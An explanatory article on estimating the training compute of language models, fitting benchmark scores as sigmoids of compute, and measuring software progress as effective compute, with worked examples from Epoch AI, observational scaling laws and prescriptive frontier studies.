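# How AI Benchmark Scores Relate to Training Compute Across Model Generations

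## Training compute, benchmark scores and effective compute

A large language model predicts text using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the developer runs huge quantities of text through the model and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to improve the predictions. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute. Models trained with more compute tend to do better on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. *AI scaling*, an overview from Epoch AI, a research group whose database covers more than 3,700 machine learning models, treats growth in scale as the central feature of AI progress.

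Newer models also reach a given score with less compute than older ones, because developers have found better methods and better data. Forecasters care how fast this happens because, as Epoch AI argues in a newsletter essay, rapid improvement would let laboratories build a given system with much less compute than today's methods require, and so perhaps much sooner. Regulators care because a rule that identifies dangerous models by their training compute needs an ever lower threshold as methods improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that such rules would probably stop working if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

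### Counting the operations

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Large training runs take 10²³ FLOPs or more, so they plot compute on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies compute by the same factor. A factor of ten is one order of magnitude.

When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it learned from, anyone can estimate the compute on the back of an envelope:

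training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains where the factor of 6 comes from. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, so this "forward pass" takes about two operations per parameter for every token (a chunk of text, often a short word or part of a longer one). Training also needs a "backward pass" to work out how each parameter contributed to the error. This takes about four operations per parameter for every token, twice as many as the forward pass, because every layer requires two calculations: how the error changes with the layer's own parameters, and how it changes with the layer's inputs. Together, the two passes take about six operations per parameter for every token.

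Parameter count alone is a poor guide to training compute, which also depends on the number of training tokens. Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²), or 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists the same figure. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) puts its compute at 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. Qwen3-8B is less than a twentieth of the size of GPT-3 but took more than five times the compute.

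Total parameter count is an even worse guide to training compute for "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of the network on each token, because the formula counts only the active parameters. Trinity Large, another open model in the *UberWeb* list, has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion on each token. It was trained on 17 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, whereas using the full parameter count would give 4 × 10²⁵.

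The formula is an approximation that leaves out, for instance, the work of comparing the tokens in a passage with one another, which grows with the length of the passage. *Apertus* (2025) instead adds up all the major operations and reports 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its open model with 70 billion parameters. For Meta's Llama 3 8B, the formula gives 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, while *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), a study of how to train model families predictably, lists 9.46 × 10²³. This gap of about 30% hardly matters when the comparisons of interest span factors of ten.

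Some developers state their training compute. Meta, for example, gave a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its largest Llama 3 model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). But the companies behind most leading closed models publish neither parameter counts nor token counts, which makes the compute of those models the hardest to estimate. Outsiders can try to work from the hardware instead, multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the fraction of that speed the run achieved. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts that fraction at 30–50% for large runs. OpenAI said that training its image model ImageGPT took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. At a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second, and assuming the run achieved 30% of it, that is about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

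For GPT-4, even the hardware and the training duration come from secondhand reports. Epoch AI classes its compute estimate as speculative, which means the 90% interval runs from 1/31 of the estimate to 31 times the estimate. Any error carries through to whatever researchers calculate from the figure. Other outside estimates start from a model's behavior. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates the sizes of closed models from how many facts they can reproduce. Epoch AI sometimes infers a closed model's compute from its benchmark scores, and it tells users to drop those entries from any study of how scores relate to compute, because the results would partly reflect the relationship assumed in making the estimates.

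### Pretraining, post-training and inference

Developers spend compute at different stages, and the studies of AI progress don't all count the same ones.

Pretraining is the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text. Researchers measure its success by the pretraining loss, also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains this loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, and the pretraining loss is the average over all tokens in the test text. A probability of 50% gives a token loss of 0.69, 10% gives 2.3, and 100% gives 0, so a lower loss is better.

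In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes using loss to compare developers' models and as a basis for shared safety standards. One obstacle is that loss depends on the test text and on how a developer splits text into tokens (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). A model with a loss of 1.5 at one company may therefore not be better than a model with a loss of 1.6 at another.

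Loss also doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. Post-training covers fine-tuning, where the model learns from chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, where it attempts tasks and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful behavior more likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that Anthropic's models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants, among other things, during reinforcement learning. In Raschka's slightly different account, pretraining gives the model its knowledge and post-training lets the model access it.

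Reinforcement learning uses more compute per token than pretraining because the model must generate text before learning from it. Generation takes two operations per parameter and learning takes the usual six, so *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts eight operations per parameter for each generated token, or ten if a reference copy of the model also processes the text. Post-training compute was once small enough to ignore. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed a range of techniques and found that fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. Developers now use reinforcement learning much more heavily but publish little about how much compute it takes, so most estimates of AI progress largely reflect pretraining, as Epoch AI acknowledges of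 its own.

Inference compute is the compute a trained model uses to answer prompts. It doesn't change the model's parameters, and each answer takes little of it. An 8-billion-parameter model that writes 10,000 tokens uses about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, around a ten-billionth of what Qwen3-8B took to train. But using more inference compute can raise scores substantially. In one case Davidson and colleagues examined, a model produced 100 candidate solutions to each math problem and a checker picked the best. This took about 200 times as much inference compute and raised the score by at least as much as 26 times the training compute would have. The "reasoning" models that now lead most benchmarks combine long written reasoning with heavier reinforcement learning and more inference compute. Epoch AI observes that these changes arrived within the same few months, so it is hard to say how much each one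 contributed.

### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the score is usually the percentage the model gets right. Random guessing sets a floor of about 25% on four-option questions and about 50% on yes-or-no questions. The ceiling is 100% in principle but often a bit lower in practice, because some questions are ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key.

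A benchmark score stops being informative near either end of its range. A weak model can improve a good deal without beating chance, and two strong models that answer nearly everything correctly may still differ a lot on harder work. Points on different benchmarks also aren't interchangeable, because five points on one may take a larger gain in ability than five points on another. Davidson and colleagues give this as their reason for wanting another unit of measurement.

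A few figures suggest that training compute is an attractive unit for comparing models, but that it takes some care to use. *Scaling with Collapse* averages scores on seven question-answering benchmarks for several open models. OLMo-2 13B, from the Allen Institute for AI, used 4.67 × 10²³ FLOP and averaged 74.8%. OLMo-2 32B, from the same family, used nearly three times as much compute (1.30 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and averaged 78.1%, which is 3.3 points higher. But Llama 3 8B averaged only 72.0%, even though it used about twice as much compute as OLMo-2 13B by the paper's count.

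### The shifting line

The standard way to picture how capability relates to training compute is a graph with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis. As the same kind of model is trained with more compute, its capability rises, in the simplest version along a straight line. If someone finds a better way to filter the training data, models trained with that method reach every level of capability with less compute, and the whole line shifts to the left.

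The size of that move is the compute efficiency gain, which some papers call the compute-equivalent gain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method as twice as good as another if it gets the same result with half the compute. If the old method needs 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some level of performance and the new one needs 1 × 10²⁴, the compute efficiency gain is 2.

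Effective compute is training compute multiplied by that gain. Because the new recipe needs half as much compute to reach the same result, a run of 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP with it has an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount the old recipe would have needed to match it. The figure is meaningful only relative to a stated older method, and choosing a different one changes it.

The same shift can also be measured vertically, as more capability for the same compute, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures progress both ways. If the line is straight, its slope converts one measure into the other. Capability is then a + b × log₁₀(compute), where b is the slope. Improving compute efficiency by a factor of g has the same effect as multiplying compute by g, which adds b × log₁₀(g) to capability at every point on the line. With a slope of 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, doubling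 efficiency adds about 3 points.

Software progress is anything that reduces the training compute needed to reach a given benchmark score. It includes better data as well as better algorithms, which is why Epoch AI has come to think the more common name, "algorithmic progress", is a bit of a misnomer. Faster or cheaper chips don't count, because they lower the price of each operation without reducing the number of operations required. Software progress and growth in training compute multiply. If a developer's training compute grows fourfold in a year and its methods become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows twelvefold. Forecasters often give growth in effective compute in orders of magnitude. For example, Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess of six orders of magnitude, a factor of a million, for the first year after AI fully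 takes over research inside an AI company.

Davidson and colleagues calculate the gain from a technique by scoring a model with and without it, estimating how much training compute the model would need to reach the higher score without the technique, and dividing that by the compute actually used. For example, Toolformer's developers taught a model with 6.7 billion parameters to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, math and dates, although GPT-3's training used about 20 times as much compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

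The procedure assumes that developers split their compute between model size and training text in the most efficient way, and many don't. Llama 3 8B, for example, was trained on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter, against fewer than 400 for OLMo-2 13B. Training a small model for that long uses extra compute, but the resulting model takes little compute to run. Some of the apparent twofold gap in efficiency therefore probably reflects a different aim rather than a worse method.

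Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, also complicates the definition. The usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model, so the distilled model looks remarkably efficient. But Epoch AI points out that this kind of efficiency doesn't let a developer surpass the best existing model, whereas a real increase in compute might.

### Two assumptions in the picture

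The graph relies on the assumption that the old and new lines are parallel. If they are, a method that halves the compute needed for a small model also halves it for a very large one, so a single factor describes the improvement at every scale. If the new line is steeper, the gain depends on the scale at which it is measured. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which the gain did vary with scale.

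The other assumption, implicit in the vertical axis, is that one number can represent capability. This assumption fails badly for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI method for fine-tuning models on human examples and preferences. Davidson and colleagues estimate that it improved instruction following as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in training compute would. The equivalent increase was more than 130-fold on some other language tests, and many more tests showed no improvement. Because the gains vary so much between tests, no single shift to the left can describe them all.

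One response is to combine many tests into a single scale, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* does. The result depends less on any one test, but it still covers only what people have built benchmarks for, and developers can tune their models to do well on those benchmarks. If models improve faster on the tests than elsewhere, estimates of software progress will be too high. Epoch AI guesses that the effect is modest, because some of what models learn carries over to other work, but has no precise way to measure the distortion.

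## Fitting one benchmark's score as a sigmoid of log compute

A straight line can't describe a benchmark score for long, because the score levels off near its floor and its ceiling. Researchers therefore usually fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts flat, climbs and then flattens out again. One way to write it is:

score = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^b)

Here C is training compute, and four numbers determine the curve:

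- The floor is the score of a model that only guesses.
- The ceiling is the score the curve approaches as compute grows without limit.
- C_mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the score is halfway between floor and ceiling. On a logarithmic scale, the curve is steepest here.
- The exponent b sets the slope. A larger b squeezes the climb into a narrower range of compute.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) uses this form for the share of training problems a model has solved. Researchers can estimate all four numbers from the data or fix some in advance. *Universal scaling law* (2026), for example, fixes the floor at 25% for HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible of four endings to a passage.

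Suppose a four-option test has a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 95%, a midpoint of 10²⁵ FLOP and b = 0.6. The formula then gives these scores:

| Training compute (FLOP) | 10²² | 10²³ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 26% | 29% | 39% | 60% | 81% | 91% |

The step from 10²² to 10²³ adds only 3 points, while the step from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ adds 21.

### Turning points into compute

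Once there is a curve, a model's distance above or below it converts into a compute factor. Where the curve is roughly straight, the conversion is:

compute factor = 10^(gap in points / points gained per tenfold compute)

On a part of the curve where scores rise 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, a model that scores 24 points above the curve performs as well as a typical model trained with about 100 times as much compute, since 24 points corresponds to two tenfold increases. If the curve describes an older method, that factor of 100 is the compute efficiency gain over it.

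The slope is in the exponent, so small errors in it change the implied factor a lot. The same 24-point gap would imply a factor of about 250 if the slope were 10 points and about 40 if it were 15 points.

Where the curve bends, finding the compute at which it reaches the model's score works better than the shortcut. But this method gets unreliable near the ends of the curve. In the table above, a model trained with 10²² FLOP that gains 3 points by lucky guessing scores as high as one trained with ten times the compute. A model that scores above the fitted ceiling has no compute equivalent.

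### Can the curve predict larger models?

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), which later papers cite as Owen (2024), was an early test of whether such curves are useful for forecasting. It covered 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, with training compute spanning five orders of magnitude. The scores came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, including its harder subset, BIG-Bench Hard.

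Epoch AI put "scaled compute" on the horizontal axis instead of raw compute. It estimated each model's loss from its parameters and training tokens, then calculated how much compute would reach that loss with the most efficient split between the two. A small model trained for unusually long, such as Llama 3 8B, therefore has less scaled compute than raw compute.

To test the method, Epoch AI held out the models with the most scaled compute, fitted a sigmoid to the rest and compared its predictions with the held-out scores. For overall scores on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU, predictions one order of magnitude ahead were off by 6 percentage points on average, and predictions further ahead were less accurate. That is decent, but where scores rise 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, a 6-point error is equivalent to a factor of about three in compute. Epoch AI also extrapolated the BIG-Bench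 curve to human-level performance, which it put at 80%. Its central estimate was that this would take 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of scaled compute, and it was 90% confident that 5 × 10²⁶, more than eight times as much, would be enough.

Individual tasks were harder to predict. The error was below 10% for over half of them but much larger for some, particularly multiple-choice tasks. A few tasks did not follow a sigmoid at all. Averaging over many tasks hides much of this variation, which is probably why the overall scores looked so orderly.

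The method also needs some models that score clearly above the floor. If every model is near the floor, many different sigmoids fit the points equally well. The scores of 26% and 29% in the example table contain almost no information about the midpoint or the ceiling, and a little noise would hide the rise between them.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, show how badly this can go. They used Delphi, a series of open models with training budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP, and tested them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Scores stayed near zero until about 10²² FLOP, and the largest model scored 25.9%. A standard fit to all the models up to 10²² FLOP gave a forecast 12 points too low, about half the true score.

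Their remedy is to give the models hints, such as part of a worked solution. More help raises scores much as more compute does, so even weak models score well above zero. The researchers fit one sigmoid to compute and hint level together, then set the hint level to zero to forecast the score on the original test. In the version that worked best on Delphi, a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced the choice of each token. This version used only models trained with 10²⁰ FLOP or less, a thousandth of the largest model's compute, and its forecast came within 3 points of that model's score.

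Across Delphi and several families of post-trained models, hints cut the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3. Small models tend to fail the tests used, so an error of 21 points is probably not typical of the standard method. Hints also require worked solutions or a stronger model, which may not exist for the capabilities forecasters care about most.

### GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5

Epoch AI later plotted scores against estimated training compute for many models from different developers. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) reports the results for GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5. GPQA Diamond consists of difficult four-option science questions, and MATH Level 5 is the hardest tier of a set of competition problems.

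On GPQA Diamond, most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP did no better than chance. Some did worse because they failed to follow the answer format. Epoch AI lists a score of 6% for Yi-1.5-34B, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, scores rose by about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, they rose by about 17 points, with much more scatter. The plots date from 2025 and omit many of the best models of the time, including OpenAI's reasoning model o1, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them.

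The scores behind the plots show that the compute equivalent of a newer model's improvement can depend on the benchmark. Meta released Llama 3 70B in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 70B in July, and Epoch AI lists the same training compute for both, 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On MATH Level 5, the newer model scored 39% and the older one 22%. At 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, that gap is equivalent to ten times the compute. On GPQA Diamond, the scores were 45% and 38%, a gap equivalent to about four times the compute. The GPQA Diamond gap may be partly noise, since Epoch AI lists standard deviations of 2.3 and 3.7 points for the two scores.

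Qwen2.5-72B, which Alibaba released that September, also used almost the same compute and scored 58% on MATH Level 5. Its 36-point lead over Llama 3 70B, which came out five months earlier, is equivalent to using about 130 times as much compute. It's hard to believe that general training methods for language models improved that much so quickly. More likely, much of the gain was specific to math.

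The fitted slopes can also be biased because the plots pool older and newer models. Denain notes that recent models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 beat older ones with the same compute. If later models also tend to use more compute, fitting a single curve mixes some of the benefit of better methods into the apparent effect of compute, so the slope is too steep and any compute factor calculated from it is too small. Many small, efficient new models would have the opposite effect. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead lets each model family have its own efficiency in turning compute into capability.

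### Fitting the best models instead of the average

A curve through the middle of the points describes a typical model, but a developer planning a training run may care more about what a good model could achieve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates the score attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute and good post-training.

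Zhang and colleagues started with about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models given the same tests, and evaluated more than 2,000 others themselves. Many of these models are variants that different people fine-tuned from the same base model. For January to March 2025 alone, the sample includes 197 variants of Llama 3 8B. Zhang and colleagues count only the base model's pretraining compute, so all 197 have the same horizontal position on the plot.

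At each level of compute, the researchers estimated the 0.98 quantile, the score that 98% of models fall below. They again fit a sigmoid, but penalized it about 49 times as much for each point a model scored above the curve as for each point a model scored below it. This pushes the curve up toward the best models.

Zhang and colleagues had good reason not to use the single best score. The best of 200 variants will usually beat the best of 10 even if nobody has found a better method, and some top scores are suspicious. One variant of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, while the next-best model built on the same base scored 36%. They didn't investigate the cause, but they mention overfitting to the benchmark and leaked test questions as possible explanations for such spikes.

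To see whether the boundary moved, the study divided the leaderboard models into four periods, one up to June 2024 and one for each of the next three quarters. It fitted the curve to the models in one period and checked how many models in the next period scored above it. The scores below are the study's estimates for 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Benchmark | What it mainly tests | Attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Boundary over time |
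|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 82.8% | Some early movement |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied reasoning | 70.0% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 56.3% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition math | 53.9% | Rose |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning | 53.5% | Stable |
| GPQA | Science | 42.4% | Stable |

"Stable" here means that the share of new models below the old boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This check can detect a boundary that is far too low but not one that is far too high, because the error would be only 2 points even if every new model fell well below the boundary. Zhang and colleagues also report the average penalty from the fitting procedure, which grows when the boundary is too high. It was stable on the same four tests.

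Compute also improved predictions less than one might expect from the neat curves. The sigmoid's average calibration error on the next period's models was 2.2%, compared with 3.6% for a baseline that ignored compute and used the same number for every model.

The stable boundaries are still hard to reconcile with rapid software progress on every test, because better methods should raise the attainable score at a given level of compute. One possible explanation is the short time span. Another is that people were often fine-tuning the same base models. Llama 3 8B alone was the base for more than 100 variants in each of the four periods, and those variants could not reflect any improvement in pretraining.

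But Zhang and colleagues also tested newer models, some released as late as March 2026 and built on new base models, and the old boundaries mostly held. The main exceptions were again on MATH Level 5, where the boundary rose at high compute but hardly moved at low compute. A single gain in compute efficiency would have shifted the whole boundary in parallel.

Plotting scores against parameter count instead of compute gives a different result. The researchers estimate that the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, between the earliest and latest models in their data. Developers now train small models on far more text, and so with much more compute. This is a likely reason for the rise at least on MMLU-Pro, where the attainable score at a given amount of compute was stable.

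Post-training matters much more on some tests than others. On MMLU-Pro, base models were close to the boundary for post-trained models, while on MATH Level 5 and IFEval they were far below it. A plot of math scores against pretraining compute therefore leaves out much of what determines the score. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with public results for leading models, many of them closed, GPQA Diamond scores rose clearly with compute but MATH Level 5 scores did not. Epoch AI's 17-point slope for MATH Level 5 is therefore less reliable than its 12-point slope for GPQA Diamond.

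The estimated boundary depends on which models people built and submitted. If a model family scores unusually well for its compute but is rare in the sample, the true boundary could be higher than the estimate.

### Why scores are harder to predict than loss

Pretraining loss usually falls smoothly as compute grows, but benchmark scores are much less regular. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced this irregularity through the steps that turn a model's probabilities into a multiple-choice score.

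The model first assigns a probability to everything it could write next, including the correct answer. The scoring program then keeps only the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Finally, it marks the question right only if the correct option has the highest probability.

Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%, so it gets the question right. A larger model might give them 4% and 5%. Its loss on the correct answer is lower, but it gets the question wrong. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers too, and these fluctuate as models grow.

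Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much each scoring step weakens the correlation with training compute, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. When only the probabilities of the listed options were counted, only 40% of questions passed that mark, and marking answers right or wrong weakened the relationship further. The other benchmarks showed the same pattern. The models were small by current standards, with at most 13 billion parameters, and the explanation applies only to multiple-choice tests, because a math problem with a free-form answer has no list of wrong options to track.

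### Predicting the loss first

The two-step method tries to take advantage of the smoother quantity. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, train a "ladder" of small models using about 1% of the compute of the model they want to forecast. They first predict the loss on the benchmark's correct answers from model size and the amount of training data, then predict the score from that loss. With compute standing in for size and data, the two steps look like this:

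task loss = E + A × C^(−α)

score = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^(k × (task loss − L_mid)))

In the loss formula, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and A and α describe how the rest shrinks as compute grows. The score formula is another sigmoid, where L_mid is the loss at the midpoint and k is the steepness. Both formulas have to be fitted to the small models' results, but each relationship is simpler than the direct one between compute and score. Task loss can also keep improving while the score stays near its floor, so it may show progress that accuracy doesn't.

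This can work very well within one controlled set of models. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fits the two steps separately for 17 tasks and combines the results into an overall score. It forecast a score of 0.384 for a model that was left out of the fit and trained with 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the model scored 0.387.

Predicting loss first and then converting it into accuracy can add errors. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and scored them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted several formulas to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used them to predict runs up to 6.7 times as large. Two-step forecasts missed by 4.4 to 4.7 points on average. A direct formula, in which the negative logarithm of accuracy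 shrinks as a power of compute, missed by 1.5 points. This formula also produces an S-shaped curve against log compute, but has only two numbers to fit for each benchmark. Krajewski and colleagues think that small errors in the predicted loss grow when the second step converts it into accuracy.

Their result doesn't rule out the two-step method for scores near the floor, because their direct fits used only runs at least 5 points above chance. They also kept the training recipe the same for those fits. When they trained another set of models on C4, a collection of web text, the same compute produced a different set of abilities, with scores close to chance on code and math however well the models did on general questions.

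Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of how loss relates to scores and judged that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly or got worse as loss improved. The 39% figure somewhat understates how many tasks a sigmoid could fit, because Lourie and colleagues looked for a straight line after a simple transformation and counted sudden S-shaped improvement as irregular. But a sigmoid wouldn't fix another problem they found, which is that changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which of two training datasets appeared better.

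*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that pretraining loss tracks capability across changes in model size, architecture and tokenizer, as long as the pretraining data stays the same. Developers usually change the data between generations, so a loss-to-score curve fitted to one generation may be wrong for the next.

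## Comparing model families trained with a fixed recipe

Comparing models trained with the same recipe helps separate the effect of compute from the effects of data and methods. Meta trained its three Llama 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, on the same 2 trillion tokens and in essentially the same way. If the largest scores higher than the smallest, the extra compute is the obvious reason. If another family scores higher than Llama 2 at the same compute, the reason must be something else, usually better data or methods.

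A pooled fit can't make this distinction. Suppose an old family scores 30 points at 10²² FLOP and 40 at 10²³, while a newer one scores 50 at 10²³ and 60 at 10²⁴. Within each family, a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. At 10²³ FLOP the newer family is 10 points ahead, which is equivalent to a tenfold gain in compute efficiency. But the best straight line through all four points rises 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, because the newer family was also trained with more compute. With that slope, the same 10-point lead implies only a 4.6-fold gain.

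Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* collects scores showing that real model families differ a lot in how well they perform for the compute they use. The largest model in BLOOM, a multilingual family from 2022, used 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP and scored 31% on MMLU, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Llama 2 7B used less than a quarter as much compute and scored 44%.

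### Observational scaling laws

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto studied scaling using about 100 existing models to avoid the expense of training their own. Their main analysis covers 77 base models (models without instruction tuning) from 21 families.

"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" starts with a table of models' scores on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag, the GSM8K math problems and HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. It then applies principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across the models, then a second sum that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component, PC-1, accounts for nearly 80% of the variation in the table, and the first three together account for about 97%.

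PC-1 is a kind of general ability score. All eight benchmarks have positive weights in it, from 0.55 for GSM8K down to 0.08 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The second component is high for models that do better at math and code than at common sense, and the third mostly reflects programming. The researchers didn't rescale the benchmarks first, so the ones where models differ most have the most influence. Using a different set of benchmarks would also change the general ability score somewhat.

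They then fit a separate straight line for each family f:

PC-1 = a_f + b_f × log₁₀(compute)

The line fits the 12 plotted families well, with R² (the share of variation the line explains) between 0.94 and 1.00. A high R² means less for Llama 2, which has only three models. The other components track compute less closely. In the Falcon family, for example, compute explains essentially none of the variation in the second component.

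The final step connects the components to a harder task, using a sigmoid that all families share:

task score ≈ sigmoid(α + β₁ × PC-1 + β₂ × PC-2 + β₃ × PC-3)

Families may differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, but two models with the same values for the three components should score about the same on the harder task, even if their training recipes differ.

### How well the predictions held up

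Ruan and colleagues usually fitted the sigmoid to the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the scores of the other 30. Their targets included four BIG-Bench tasks on which earlier research had found sudden jumps in performance. For the two arithmetic tasks, they fitted it only to models below a quarter of the usual compute limit, because too many of the others already had nearly perfect scores. The table shows their squared errors converted into typical errors in percentage points.

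| Task | Predicting from compute | From PC-1 alone | From three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 16 | 5 |
| Persian question answering | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 27 | 60 | 13 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 33 | 25 | 11 |

Three components predicted performance more accurately than compute on every task, but PC-1 alone was less accurate than compute on two of them. A single general score can evidently miss abilities that a particular task depends on. The results for three components may slightly overstate their accuracy, since the researchers chose three partly because it predicted best. To guard against overfitting, they published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, where the formulas still predicted more accurately than compute.

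They also predicted how well instruction-tuned models would work as agents, which take many steps to complete a task. They used two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, and held out the highest-scoring 10% of models on each. The typical error was about 1.5 points on AgentBench, where the held-out models were GPT-4 and Claude 2, and 6 points on AgentBoard, where only GPT-4 was held out. HumanEval had the largest weight in both predictions. These are good results, but each comes from only one or two held-out models.

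The comparison with compute is also somewhat unfair. A developer knows a model's planned compute in advance, but can calculate its components only after training it and running the standard benchmarks. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sloth* that the method therefore can't help a developer decide whether to train a larger model. It does show that scores on standard benchmarks contain a lot of information about scores on harder ones.

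### Converting a score into another family's compute

The family lines also provide a way to express any model's ability as an amount of compute. Ruan and colleagues ask how much compute a chosen reference family would need to match the model. Using PC-1 alone as the measure of ability, the answer comes from solving the family's line for compute:

log₁₀(equivalent compute) = (PC-1 − a_f) / b_f

The paper's measure is the weighted sum of all three components for a particular task, so the answer also depends on the task.

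The Llama 2 line, PC-1 = −0.92 + 0.52x, where x is the logarithm of compute in units of 10²¹ FLOP, can be used to convert a model's PC-1 into the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it. For a model with a PC-1 of 0.30, x = (0.30 + 0.92) / 0.52 = 2.35, so the equivalent compute is about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The calculation doesn't use the model's own training compute, so it works even for closed models. If the developer discloses that figure, dividing the equivalent compute by it gives the model's compute efficiency gain over Llama 2.

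The same calculation with other reference families gives very different answers:

| Reference family | Line | Compute needed for PC-1 = 0.30 | Compute factor for a 0.2 rise in PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 | −0.52 + 0.43x | 8.1 × 10²² | 2.9 |
| Llama 2 | −0.92 + 0.52x | 2.2 × 10²³ | 2.4 |
| Llama | −0.64 + 0.38x | 3.0 × 10²³ | 3.4 |
| Falcon | −0.44 + 0.29x | 3.6 × 10²³ | 4.9 |
| OPT | −0.41 + 0.13x | 2.9 × 10²⁶ | 35 |

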